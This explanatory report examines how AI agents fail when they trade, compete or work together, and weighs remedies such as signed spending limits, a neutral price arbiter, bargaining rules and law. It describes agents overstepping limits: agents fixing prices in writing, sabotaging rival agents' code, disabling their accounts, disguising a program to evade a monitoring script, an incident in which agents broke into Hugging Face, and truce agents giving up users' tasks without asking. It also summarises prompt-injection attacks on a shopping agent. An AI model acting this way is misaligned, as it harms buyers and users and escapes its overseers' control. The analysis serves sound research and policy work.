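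A cartel can also break down quickly. In a July 2026 round, the machines' owners paid $1.50 a bottle, and GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. Reece (2026), quoting TechCrunch, recounts that once Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 had agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14. The cut saved buyers one cent a bottle, and if they all went to the cheapest machine, Sol would have made 64 cents on every bottle sold instead of 65 cents on a third of them.

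Sol finished the year with about $7,400, Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200, according to TechFeed. (Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) gives a balance of $11,182 for Opus 5, but that figure comes from a separate test in which it had no competitors.) One round isn't enough to show that Sol won because it cheated. But the formula only describes when a high price can last, and agents that could all profit from an agreement may still break it.

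Competition law usually bans explicit collusion, such as the vending agents' written agreements, but tacit collusion, such as silently matching a rival's prices, may not legally count as collusion. A real company could be horrified to find an email in which its agent confirms a cartel, even if the cartel made money. So an agent that fixes prices in writing may well have failed its principal in a way that an agent that silently matches prices has not.

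Language models have started to set some real prices. Fish and colleagues mention pricing tools at Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Xianyu, Alibaba's second-hand marketplace. They also cite research in which markups grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing, of any kind, than at other firms. This could reflect collusion, but it could equally mean that the software is better at estimating what customers will pay. The research doesn't establish that language-model agents have colluded in a live market.

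### Three agents and one codebase

Unlike sellers, who share an interest in high prices, the agents that sabotaged each other in Anthropic's software experiment had tasks that could not all succeed. Anthropic told three copies of a Claude model to rewrite the same Python program, one in Rust, one in Go and one in TypeScript. None of the copies knew about the others. Each episode lasted up to four hours, and Anthropic ran 120 episodes with each model.

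Every model soon treated the others' interference as deliberate and tried to stop it. An Opus 4.6 agent planned to disguise its Rust program as the TypeScript version so that a competitor's monitoring script would leave it alone. Other agents disabled their competitors' accounts.

Anthropic sorted the endings into four kinds. An episode ended by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if they all agreed on a solution. The fourth kind covered episodes that never settled.

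| Model | How the conflict ended |
|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | Mostly by force or not at all |
| Opus 4.8 | Mostly settled within two hours |
| Mythos Preview | Mostly settled within two hours, sometimes by force at first and then by truce |
| Mythos 5 | By truce in 98% of episodes, sometimes after a lockout that the agents reversed |

The 98% figure is less reassuring than it looks because it includes episodes in which one agent had already won by force before it relented. Anthropic concludes that stronger models are not simply better at this, since the Mythos models often locked the others out before making peace. An agent that can win quickly can do damage before it apologises.

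A truce could also leave some users' tasks undone. In some truces, the agents sensibly removed their hostile code, explained the conflict and asked for a human. In several episodes, though, Mythos 5 agents settled the conflict themselves by testing which language made the program run fastest. The Rust agent had proposed the contest partly because it expected to win, and it reminded itself not to be seen "metric shopping", or choosing measurements that suited it. The Go and TypeScript agents accepted the result and gave up their users' tasks.

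*The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), a commentary on the experiment, argues that the agents had taken over a decision that belonged to the users. That seems right, though the tasks were incompatible before the contest began. One program could not move to three languages at once, so at least two users were going to be disappointed however the conflict ended. They might have accepted Rust if someone had asked them, but because of the contest they lost the chance to argue, compromise or tell their agents to stop.

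The experiment shows what can happen once agents are in conflict, but not how often conflicts arise. Anthropic deliberately gave the agents conflicting tasks, although it says behaviour in a real deployment inspired the design. The agents also had enough control over the machines to lock each other out, and a careful company would not normally give them that much control. All of them were Claude models, so the results may not hold for a mix of models from different companies.

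### Too many requests and too few ideas

A third experiment by Anthropic comes closest to producing a result that nobody wanted. Agents had to get their jobs accepted by a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They soon flooded it using programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs.

Reasonable agents could still overload the system. If it picks requests more or less at random, an agent that asks twice as often gets about twice the chance of a place, provided the others don't copy it. Once they all do, each has the same chance as before, and the system has more requests to reject. An agent that slowed down would only improve the others' chances. This can happen without any agent misreading its instructions, though one with better judgement might at least have told its principal that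 the system was overloaded.

Copies of one model tend to make the same choice, which probably made things worse. Anthropic also saw this in tests with a huge number of options. When 30 agents started work on a game at the same moment, 18 of them gave their part of the project the same name, "mvp-game-loop". Several agents in a writing workshop called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission", although nobody had suggested a subject. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the others but all do better if they cooperate, the agents all betrayed each other at the same time, even though they could talk to each other.

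Similar agents can be dangerous without making more mistakes on average. Suppose that 30 guests' agents each have a 10% chance of misreading a hotel's cancellation terms. If they reason independently, about three will get the terms wrong, and the hotel can sort out three complaints. If they all reason identically, the average is still three, but there is a 90% chance that none of them gets the terms wrong and a 10% chance that all 30 do. A guest who tests her own agent would find the same 10% error rate in both cases, so she couldn't tell whether the other agents would make the same mistakes as hers.

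Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more than this, since they will have different instructions and histories and will not all be Claude. How much more they will vary is unknown, and it matters for both queues and prices.

### Pipelines under one owner

Agents in a pipeline also fail, even though their interests usually don't conflict. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025), an early study of the problem, divides the failures into 14 types under three headings: poor specification or design, agents working at cross purposes, and inadequate checking of the result.

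Later models have solved some of these problems, though not always by learning to work together. Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a fantasy game, and all the games were bad. In the runs with 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared code and completed few of them, often because the changes conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, but mainly by staying out of each other's files. Only Sonnet 5 shared files and still finished most of its work.

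Appointing one agent chief executive made little difference. *The Agents Called a Truce* plausibly suggests that this was because the agent had a title but no power. It could not cancel another agent's work or control a budget, so the others obeyed it only as far as their instructions led them to.

Some tasks are hard to divide among agents. Anthropic's engineers found that a team of agents worked smoothly when each could fix a different failing test. When the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, which is one enormous task, they each hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote one another's changes. Every agent could work hard and competently in this situation and the project would still make no progress.

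Groups can also reach worse decisions than a single agent. In another of Anthropic's tests, four agents had to choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts they all shared pointed to the wrong option, and facts held by individual agents pointed to the right one. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time, but groups running on Mythos 5 did so about 85% of the time, and groups running on the other models 17% to 36% of the time. When groups chose wrongly, the agents that held the additional facts either did not mention them or did not press them.

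Using more agents does not always make the result worse. When 45 agents running on Mythos Preview shared a forum while looking for security flaws in 15 software projects, they found 266 flaws. Agents that could not communicate found 21, but they produced only about a quarter as much text, and Anthropic had confined them to the core parts of each project. In those parts, the two methods found about as many flaws for the same amount of work. The forum's agents did not depend on one another's results, so one agent's mistake could not spoil the others' work.

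According to Anderson, some of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 treated other agents' involvement as a reason to carry on. An agent can therefore take a message from another agent as permission as well as information, at least if it is already misbehaving. OpenAI believes that training agents to work under a coordinating agent made them more willing to defer to others. This is useful in a pipeline where all the agents have the same owner, but risky when they have different owners.

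### Whose agent failed?

A one-overseer problem statement is incomplete only if something goes wrong although every agent does what its principal wants.

| Case | Did an agent fail its principal? | Who lost? |
|---|---|---|
| Sellers' agents raise prices without messages (simulation) | No | Buyers |
| Agents agree on prices in writing (simulation) | Yes, if the seller wants to obey competition law | Buyers, and sellers if someone finds out |
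| Agents sabotage each other's code (experiment) | Yes | Probably all three users |
| Two agents give up after a contest (experiment) | Yes, since they did not ask their users | Two of the three users |
| Agents flood a queue (experiment) | Not clearly | Everyone with a job in the queue |
| A group overlooks the decisive fact (experiment) | Yes, through lack of skill | The group's owner |
| Agents overwrite each other's fixes (one owner's project) | As a team, yes | The owner |
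| The Hugging Face break-in (real incident during a test) | Yes | OpenAI and Hugging Face |

In most of these cases, an agent failed its principal. This is true of the pipelines even where it is hard to name the agent at fault, because an owner can treat the whole pipeline as one AI system and ask whether it did what she wanted. The kernel project, for example, did not do what its owner wanted. Such cases are a good reason to test agents in groups, as people who hold the interaction view recommend, but they don't require a different definition of alignment.

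Silent price-matching counts against the one-overseer statement, but it isn't quite a result nobody wanted, because the sellers presumably benefit from it. The flooded queue is a better example of such a result, but the evidence for it is weaker. Anthropic gives figures for only one run and doesn't show that a more thoughtful agent could not have done better for its principal.

### Replacing one agent at a time

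Researchers could check whether any agent was at fault by rerunning a failure with one agent replaced by the best available representative of the same principal, perhaps a human expert, and keeping the others the same. If that principal did better, the original agent had represented her poorly. If the researchers tried this for each agent in turn and no replacement helped its own principal, the fault would lie in the situation, which economists would call an equilibrium.

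In the coding conflict, a replacement agent that stopped and consulted its user at the first sign of trouble would probably help her. In the queue, though, a replacement that sent fewer requests might get even fewer jobs through. Fish and colleagues have shown that researchers can reset a simulation and change one agent's plans, so the method is practical for experiments. Applying it to a large and varied set of failures would show what share of them involve no faulty agent.

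Researchers cannot rerun live markets, so the most useful way to study prices there is to compare markets where one of two sellers has adopted a language-model agent with markets where both have. If the agents are only setting prices more skilfully, profits should rise even when just one seller has an agent. If they collude, prices should rise much more when both sellers have one. Researchers would need to know which sellers use agents and when they started, which companies rarely disclose. They would also need the prices buyers actually paid, because a shop's website would not show that its sales agent had sold the $200 shoes for $184.

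## What signed authority, neutral arbiters and bargaining rules can fix

In the invented shoe purchase, the user's signed mandate kept her agent under $200 but gave her no way to judge whether $184 was a good price. The shop had no signed record of its $190 minimum. Developers, lawyers and regulators have proposed ways to fill gaps like these, from stricter limits on agents to code that sets the price for them.

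### What a signature or an approval can stop

A spending limit enforced by ordinary code is the best remedy for an agent that overspends, as some did in Zhu and colleagues' simulation. A seller's messages can't change the limit because the code doesn't process them.

Some companies already restrict what agents can do with real money. Finance Magnates' *Claude Powers Nine of Ten Broker AI Agents* describes a wave of retail brokers that connected AI agents to customers' live trading accounts within about six months. None of the services it covers lets an agent deposit, withdraw or move a customer's money, though the agent can still lose it by trading badly.

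Security researchers have published little on payment mandates. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) describes attacks on a shopping agent built on an early version of AP2 with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Planted text changed which products the agent ranked first, and another attack made it reveal private data about its user. Neither attack required a forged signature, because both targeted the model's judgement rather than the mandate. One agent on one model is too small a sample to estimate how often such attacks would work.

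Human approval could in principle catch a bad purchase that falls within the limit. When Anthropic released a browser extension for Claude in August 2025, Claude asked the user by default before buying anything or sharing personal data. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI security, called this the most open-eyed approach he had seen, but said it "still feels doomed to failure". He did not think it reasonable to expect ordinary users to make good decisions about the security risks.

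People also have limited time to check their agents' work. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their Claude agents produced. Many have started building tools to monitor the agents instead. A household's shopping agent would produce far less to read, but its purchases would also be smaller. In Project Deal, having the weaker model cost a buyer about $2.45 per item. If a user values her time at $30 an hour, a five-minute check takes $2.50 worth of it, slightly more than the loss she is trying to prevent.

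The check may not even reveal the loss, since people in that experiment did not seem to notice worse deals. A screen that shows only the terms can help a user spot the wrong shoe size or a second identical snowboard, but to spot a high price, she would also need to see what other people recently paid.

Having to ask for approval gives an agent some protection in a negotiation. If it cannot commit its user without her consent, a seller cannot trick it into doing so, and when pressured it can truthfully say that it has to check with her. But waiting for approval takes time, and a hotel might give its last room to someone else in the meantime.

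### A price set by code

Cognizant's arbiter removes the agents' control over the price. Babak Hodjat, the company's chief AI officer, built it as ordinary code that both sides must use. Agents can still search for hotels and ask questions, but any price they mention in conversation is only informational.

The buyer's side creates a mandate that states what she wants and her private price ceiling. Each seller's software sends the arbiter a sealed bid, and the seller's language model does not choose the price. The arbiter returns either a binding offer or a notice that no agreement is possible. If the buyer approves the offer, the system puts a hold on the money, confirms that the trip is still available and issues a receipt.

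In Cognizant's example, a consumer wants a Christmas trip to Santa Cruz and will pay up to $1,000. A travel site lists a suitable package at $1,050 but would accept $910. Let *S* be the seller's floor and *U* the lower of the buyer's ceiling and the list price, here $1,000. If *S* is above *U*, there is no deal. Otherwise, the arbiter chooses the price *p* that maximises

$$(U-p)(p-S), \quad \text{which gives} \quad p=\frac{U+S}{2}=\frac{1000+910}{2}=955$$

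The first bracket is what the buyer saves compared with her ceiling, and the second is what the seller earns above its floor. At $955 each side gains $45 and the product is 2,025. At $970 the buyer would gain $30 and the seller $60, and the product would be only 1,800. Economists call $955 the Nash bargaining solution with equal weights for both sides. An arbiter could choose different weights, and giving the seller 60% of the total gain would set the price at $964, so both sides need to trust whoever runs the arbiter.

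An arbiter would have prevented the dispute over the running shoes by setting the price at $194.50, given a floor of $190, a usual price of $199 and a ceiling of $200. The shop would have had no grounds for complaint, but the user would have paid $10.50 more.

A neutral arbiter could also take away much of a stronger model's advantage. In Project Deal, Rowan's bike sold for $38 or $65 depending on which model sold it, whereas an arbiter given the same seller's minimum and buyer's maximum would have set the same price both times. A sales agent could not change that price with flattery, threats or injected instructions. It might still learn the buyer's maximum if the buyer's agent knew the figure and accidentally revealed it.

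Cognizant has only demonstrated the arbiter so far. In November it added the arbiter to Cailville, a demonstration environment. There, the arbiter accepted one booking at the Seabreeze Inn and rejected another with a lower maximum price. Cognizant calls the arbiter a "minimum viable implementation", and its articles do not compare the results with those of agents that haggle freely.

### Why a seller might not report its real floor

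The seller's language model cannot invent a bid, but the seller can still misreport its floor. If the travel site reports a floor of $980 instead of its true $910, the arbiter sets the price at $990, and the site earns $80 instead of $45. But the site takes a risk by lying, because if the buyer's ceiling were only $970, the false report would lose a sale that an honest one would have closed at $940.

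How much a seller should exaggerate depends on what it knows about its buyers. Suppose buyers honestly report their price ceilings, which are equally likely to be anywhere between $880 and $1,000.

| Reported floor | Price if the ceiling is $1,000 | Chance of a sale | Seller's average profit per buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| $910 (the truth) | $955 | 75% | $16.88 |
| $940 | $970 | 50% | $22.50 |
| $980 | $990 | 17% | $12.50 |

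The seller does best by reporting $940, which earns it a third more than a truthful report would, while $980 is too high. Reporting $940 also loses the seller a third of its sales and lowers buyers' average gain from $16.88 to $7.50. A hotel chain could work out its best report from past bookings. The arbiter removes the advantage of having a more persuasive agent, but the side with more data can still choose a better number to report.

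Buyers have a reason to misreport too. If the consumer had given a ceiling of $940, she would have paid $925 for the same trip. Because a generous limit raises the price under the arbiter, choosing one is harder than under AP2, where she can safely set a limit well above the price she expects because it only serves to stop an expensive mistake.

Chatterjee and Samuelson (1983), in *Bargaining under Incomplete Information*, worked out what happens when a buyer and a seller both misstate their limits in their own favor. In their model, each side submits a sealed price, and they trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's. Each knows their own limit but only the likely range of the other's. Chatterjee and Samuelson looked for an equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side could do better by changing only its own.

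Suppose that the seller's real floor *s* and the buyer's real ceiling *b* are both equally likely to be anywhere between $880 and $1,000. In one equilibrium,

$$\text{the seller reports } 910+\tfrac{2}{3}(s-880), \quad \text{the buyer reports } 890+\tfrac{2}{3}(b-880)$$

The travel site would report $930 and the consumer $970, so they would trade at $950, only $5 less than if both had been honest. Misreporting prevents deals when the limits are closer together, because the reports overlap only if the buyer's limit *b* is at least $30 more than the seller's limit *s*. A buyer who would pay $960 and a seller who would take $940 would miss a deal worth $20. On these assumptions, about 44% of worthwhile deals fail, but they are the least valuable ones, so the loss is about 16% of the possible gain.

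### The limit on any arbiter

A cleverer formula cannot remove this problem. In *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) considered one buyer and one seller with private limits, where neither can be sure in advance that a deal is worthwhile. They proved that no rules can meet all of these conditions:

- Each side does best by reporting its real limit if the other does the same.
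- Neither side expects to lose by taking part.
- The buyer's payment covers everything the seller receives, with no outside money.
- Every worthwhile deal goes through.

Cognizant's arbiter does not meet the first condition because Nash bargaining does not guarantee truthful bids, as Hodjat acknowledges. It meets the second because nobody has to trade at a price worse than the limit they reported, and the third because the buyer pays exactly what the seller gets. It would meet the fourth only if everyone reported their limits honestly.

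Other rules give up something else. In the Santa Cruz example, they would work as follows.

| Rule | Result with honest reports | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| The arbiter's midpoint | Both sides trade at $955 | Honest reports, and therefore some worthwhile deals |
| The buyer pays the seller's floor, and the seller receives the buyer's ceiling | The buyer pays $910 and the seller gets $1,000 | Someone else has to supply $90 |
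| A price of $950 fixed in advance, which either side may refuse | Both sides trade at $950 | Some worthwhile deals, such as one between a $910 floor and a $940 ceiling |

Under the second rule, neither side has a reason to lie, because its report does not affect its own price. But the rule needs a subsidy, which makes it impractical for ordinary shopping. Myerson and Satterthwaite also showed that when both sides' limits are spread evenly over the same range, no rule that meets the second and third conditions can do better on average than Chatterjee and Samuelson's equilibrium. The 16% loss therefore does not result from a flaw in Cognizant's code.

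More competition can reduce the loss, since the theorem covers one buyer and one seller. In Cognizant's example, three travel sites bid for the same trip, and one that exaggerates its floor may lose the order to another. Sealed bids could also make collusion harder, because rivals cannot see when one of them offers a discount. *Virtual Agent Economies* considers auctions as a way to divide resources fairly among agents. None of this helps much with Celine's folding bike, which may have only one seller and one interested buyer.

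A buyer can also use the midpoint to work out the seller's limit, which it is supposed to protect. If her ceiling is $1,000 and the offer is $955, she can double the offer and subtract her ceiling to get the seller's reported floor of $910. She could then reject the offer and try again with a ceiling of $910. The November version restricts repeated negotiations over identical bookings to prevent this. A buyer might get around the restriction by asking about a different night first or using a second account, unless the arbiter can recognise similar requests and verify who is making them.

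The arbiter also handles only price, so a guest cannot offer to accept stricter cancellation terms in return for a better room. It could not have arranged the day out with a dog in Project Deal, because the outing involved no money. Hodjat warns that an arbiter could become a bottleneck for the whole market, and thinks that companies trusted by both sides would have to run it.

### Rules for how agents bargain

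Anthropic appears to be exploring a way to let agents keep haggling under rules of conduct. The Financial Times' *Anthropic turns to lawyers to help AI agents strike deals* (2026) reported on 18 October that Anthropic was in talks with law firms, and NDTV Profit attributes the news to two people familiar with the company's thinking.

Nearly all the details of Anthropic's talks with law firms about negotiation rules for AI agents come from unnamed people. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 与律所商讨 AI 代理谈判规则*, one said Anthropic was considering how often an agent should consult its user during a negotiation, and how wary it should be of another agent without becoming paranoid. A second described a possible document in which the user would confirm the agent's task and rules. Clubic also attributes these claims to separate people, but Colliander attributes both to the same person. Anthropic declined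 to comment, and there is no published set of norms to assess.

Lawyers' rules give some idea of what Anthropic might find. Under the American Bar Association's Model Rule 4.1, a lawyer may not knowingly make a false statement of material fact to the other side, but generally has no duty to volunteer facts that would help them. The official comment treats statements about the price a client would accept as ordinary bargaining, not as statements of material fact. A selling agent that followed this rule could keep quiet about a faulty latch but could not invent a rival buyer. A buying agent could claim that its limit was $60 when it was really $100.

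The rules developers have published for their models are in some ways stricter. Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Claude should basically never lie to anyone it deals with, so the claim about $60 would probably break the rules even though a lawyer could make it. Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other party in a negotiation without representing that party's interests, and should treat instructions from another party's agent as information. OpenAI's Model Spec similarly gives no authority by default to instructions in quoted text or tool output. These documents describe what the developers want, but a model's behaviour can fall far short of that, as it did when agents revealed their positions to Inject+Voss.

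An honesty rule would be most useful if both sides' agents followed it. A guest's agent could then rely on a hotel agent's claim that only one room was left. But Anthropic can write rules only for Claude, and a hotel could choose an agent from a developer with looser rules.

Agents may lose little by bargaining considerately. In Anthropic's book swap, half the agents had instructions to be ruthless, and the other half had instructions to care also about whether everyone got a book they liked. The considerate agents were twice as likely to accept a lower-ranked book, but the ruthless agents scored only 0.02 points higher on a scale from 0 to 1. Using Opus instead of Haiku raised the score by 0.12. Clubic notes that these scores used Claude's ranking of the books, not the participants' own, so they are only a rough measure of how happy people were. The participants were also colleagues swapping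 books, and a company negotiating a large contract might lose more by being considerate.

In the same September report, according to Colliander, Anthropic's researchers compared AI agents with human representatives. American stockbrokers must seek the best available price, and brokers and advisers must pass licensing exams. The researchers suggested that AI agents might need similar certificates and a test of whether an agent has understood its client.

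A test of understanding, like the simple ranking exercise in the book swap, could catch failures that a mandate or an arbiter would miss. A duty to get the best price would be harder to enforce. Investigators can compare a broker's trades with the exchange prices at that moment, but there is no such record for a ten-year-old folding bike. A certificate would also need renewing as attackers found new tricks, and it is worthless if the certifier doesn't check, as TRUSTe showed.

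### Contracts that nobody read

Section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that almost every US state has adopted, allows two parties' "electronic agents" to form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did or agreed. The Act defines an electronic agent as a program or other automated means that acts or responds without a person's review. In April, Anthropic wrote that the legal frameworks for AI models that transact for people "simply don't exist yet", which is too strong on the question of whether two agents can make a contract.

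The shoe shop would therefore have trouble getting out of the $184 sale by arguing that nobody there had looked at it. Under the law's official commentary, an electronic agent is a tool, and the person who uses it is responsible for the result. The drafters also foresaw that artificial intelligence might produce agents that act autonomously, and left courts room to interpret the definition of an electronic agent accordingly.

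Section 14 leaves the terms of the contract to other law. If the buyer's agent had tricked the shop's agent with an injected instruction, the shop might rely on the law of fraud or mistake, but section 14 has no rule for applying those doctrines to a deceived program. Section 10 lets an individual undo certain errors she makes when dealing with the other side's electronic agent, if that agent gave her no chance to correct them, but it does not clearly cover an error by her own agent.

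Clubic explains that a mandate under Article 1984 of the French Civil Code gives another person the power to act in the principal's name, and that this person may not go beyond that power. This is close to what a signed limit is meant to achieve, but the rule does not automatically apply to an AI agent, because an agent is not a person.

Some newer rules concern liability. California's Assembly Bill 316, in effect since 1 January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending themselves by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that the system did not cause the harm or that nobody could have foreseen it. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software, applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It provides compensation for injuries, damaged property and lost data, but not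 for purely financial loss, such as paying too much for a holiday.

No court decision from 2026 appears to settle who pays when an agent simply makes a poor deal. In August, the Ninth Circuit treated Perplexity's assistant as a tool, but the case concerned access to Amazon's site, not the terms of a purchase. Finance Magnates found that regulators also had no specific rules for AI agents on retail trading accounts and were applying existing ones.

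### Market rules and the companies behind the agents

An agent can also favour the company that supplies it at its user's expense. In *AI agents*, about its opinion of 17 July 2026, the French competition authority (Autorité de la concurrence) warns that advertising and partnerships may influence which products an agent recommends. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together hold more than 84% of the market it studied, so a shop that stops appearing in their agents' answers may have few other ways to reach their users.

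Much of this is a forecast, since the authority noted that buying entirely through an agent might not yet be possible in France. Less than 5% of online shops' traffic currently comes from AI agents, but the authority expects this could reach 20% to 25% by 2030. PPC Land reports that when the authority tested agents in May 2026, the sites an agent visited most were not always the ones it listed for the user as its sources. The authority warned that the tests were not statistically significant.

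The authority is also concerned that a dominant company could shape a technical protocol to suit its own agent or shop, so it wants open standards that companies develop together. It prefers to apply existing law and try non-binding guidance first, and wants any new legislation to be made at EU level. Some of the companies it consulted pointed to a risk of algorithmic collusion if agents begin to negotiate prices.

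California has gone a little further on collusion. Since January 2026, Assembly Bill 325 has specifically banned using a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, as well as coercing another business into adopting the algorithm's recommended price. The law may still not cover two shops whose agents match each other's public prices without communicating, because the shops haven't agreed to anything or coerced anyone.

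Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, expects a few platforms to govern their own agents tightly while nobody can settle disputes that span platforms. He asks whether a person harmed by the combined actions of many agents could reach anyone with the authority to put it right. In the flooded queue in Anthropic's experiment, for example, an operator could limit how often each agent sends requests. But if the agents came from several platforms and no operator had that power, a user whose job was rejected would have no obvious place to complain.

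The last column of the table shows what could still go wrong if a market used all of these designs.

| Failure | Signed limits and approval | Neutral arbiter | Bargaining rules and certificates | Law | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent exceeds its limit | Stop the payment | Rejects the deal | Help a little | May help afterwards | AP2 has no equivalent mandate for the seller's agent |
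| A weaker agent pays too much within the limit | Work only if the user notices | Removes the haggling | Could identify weak agents | Rarely helps | The side with more data can still report a better number |
| An agent buys the wrong thing | Approval may catch it | No effect | A test of understanding might catch it | May allow a return | A short interview leaves out much of what a user wants |
| An agent reveals its user's limit | No effect | Helps, but the price can reveal it | Help if the model follows them | May treat it as fraud | New attacks may still work |
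| The other side lies | No effect on the lie | Ignores lies in conversation, but not false limits | Help if both sides follow them | May punish fraud | Lies are hard to prove |
| A worthwhile deal falls through | No effect | Still loses some deals | Honest disclosure might help | No effect | No arbiter can avoid this without giving up something else |
| Sellers' agents silently keep prices high | No effect | Sealed bids may make it harder | Would have to bind the sellers' agents | Mostly covers explicit agreements | Silent price-matching may be legal |
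| An agent favours its supplier's partners | Work only if the user notices | No effect on which sellers the agent consults | Could test its recommendations | Competition and consumer law may apply | Users cannot see what the agent left out |
| Agents flood a shared queue | No effect | No effect | Could limit requests | Rarely helps | Nobody may have authority over all the agents |
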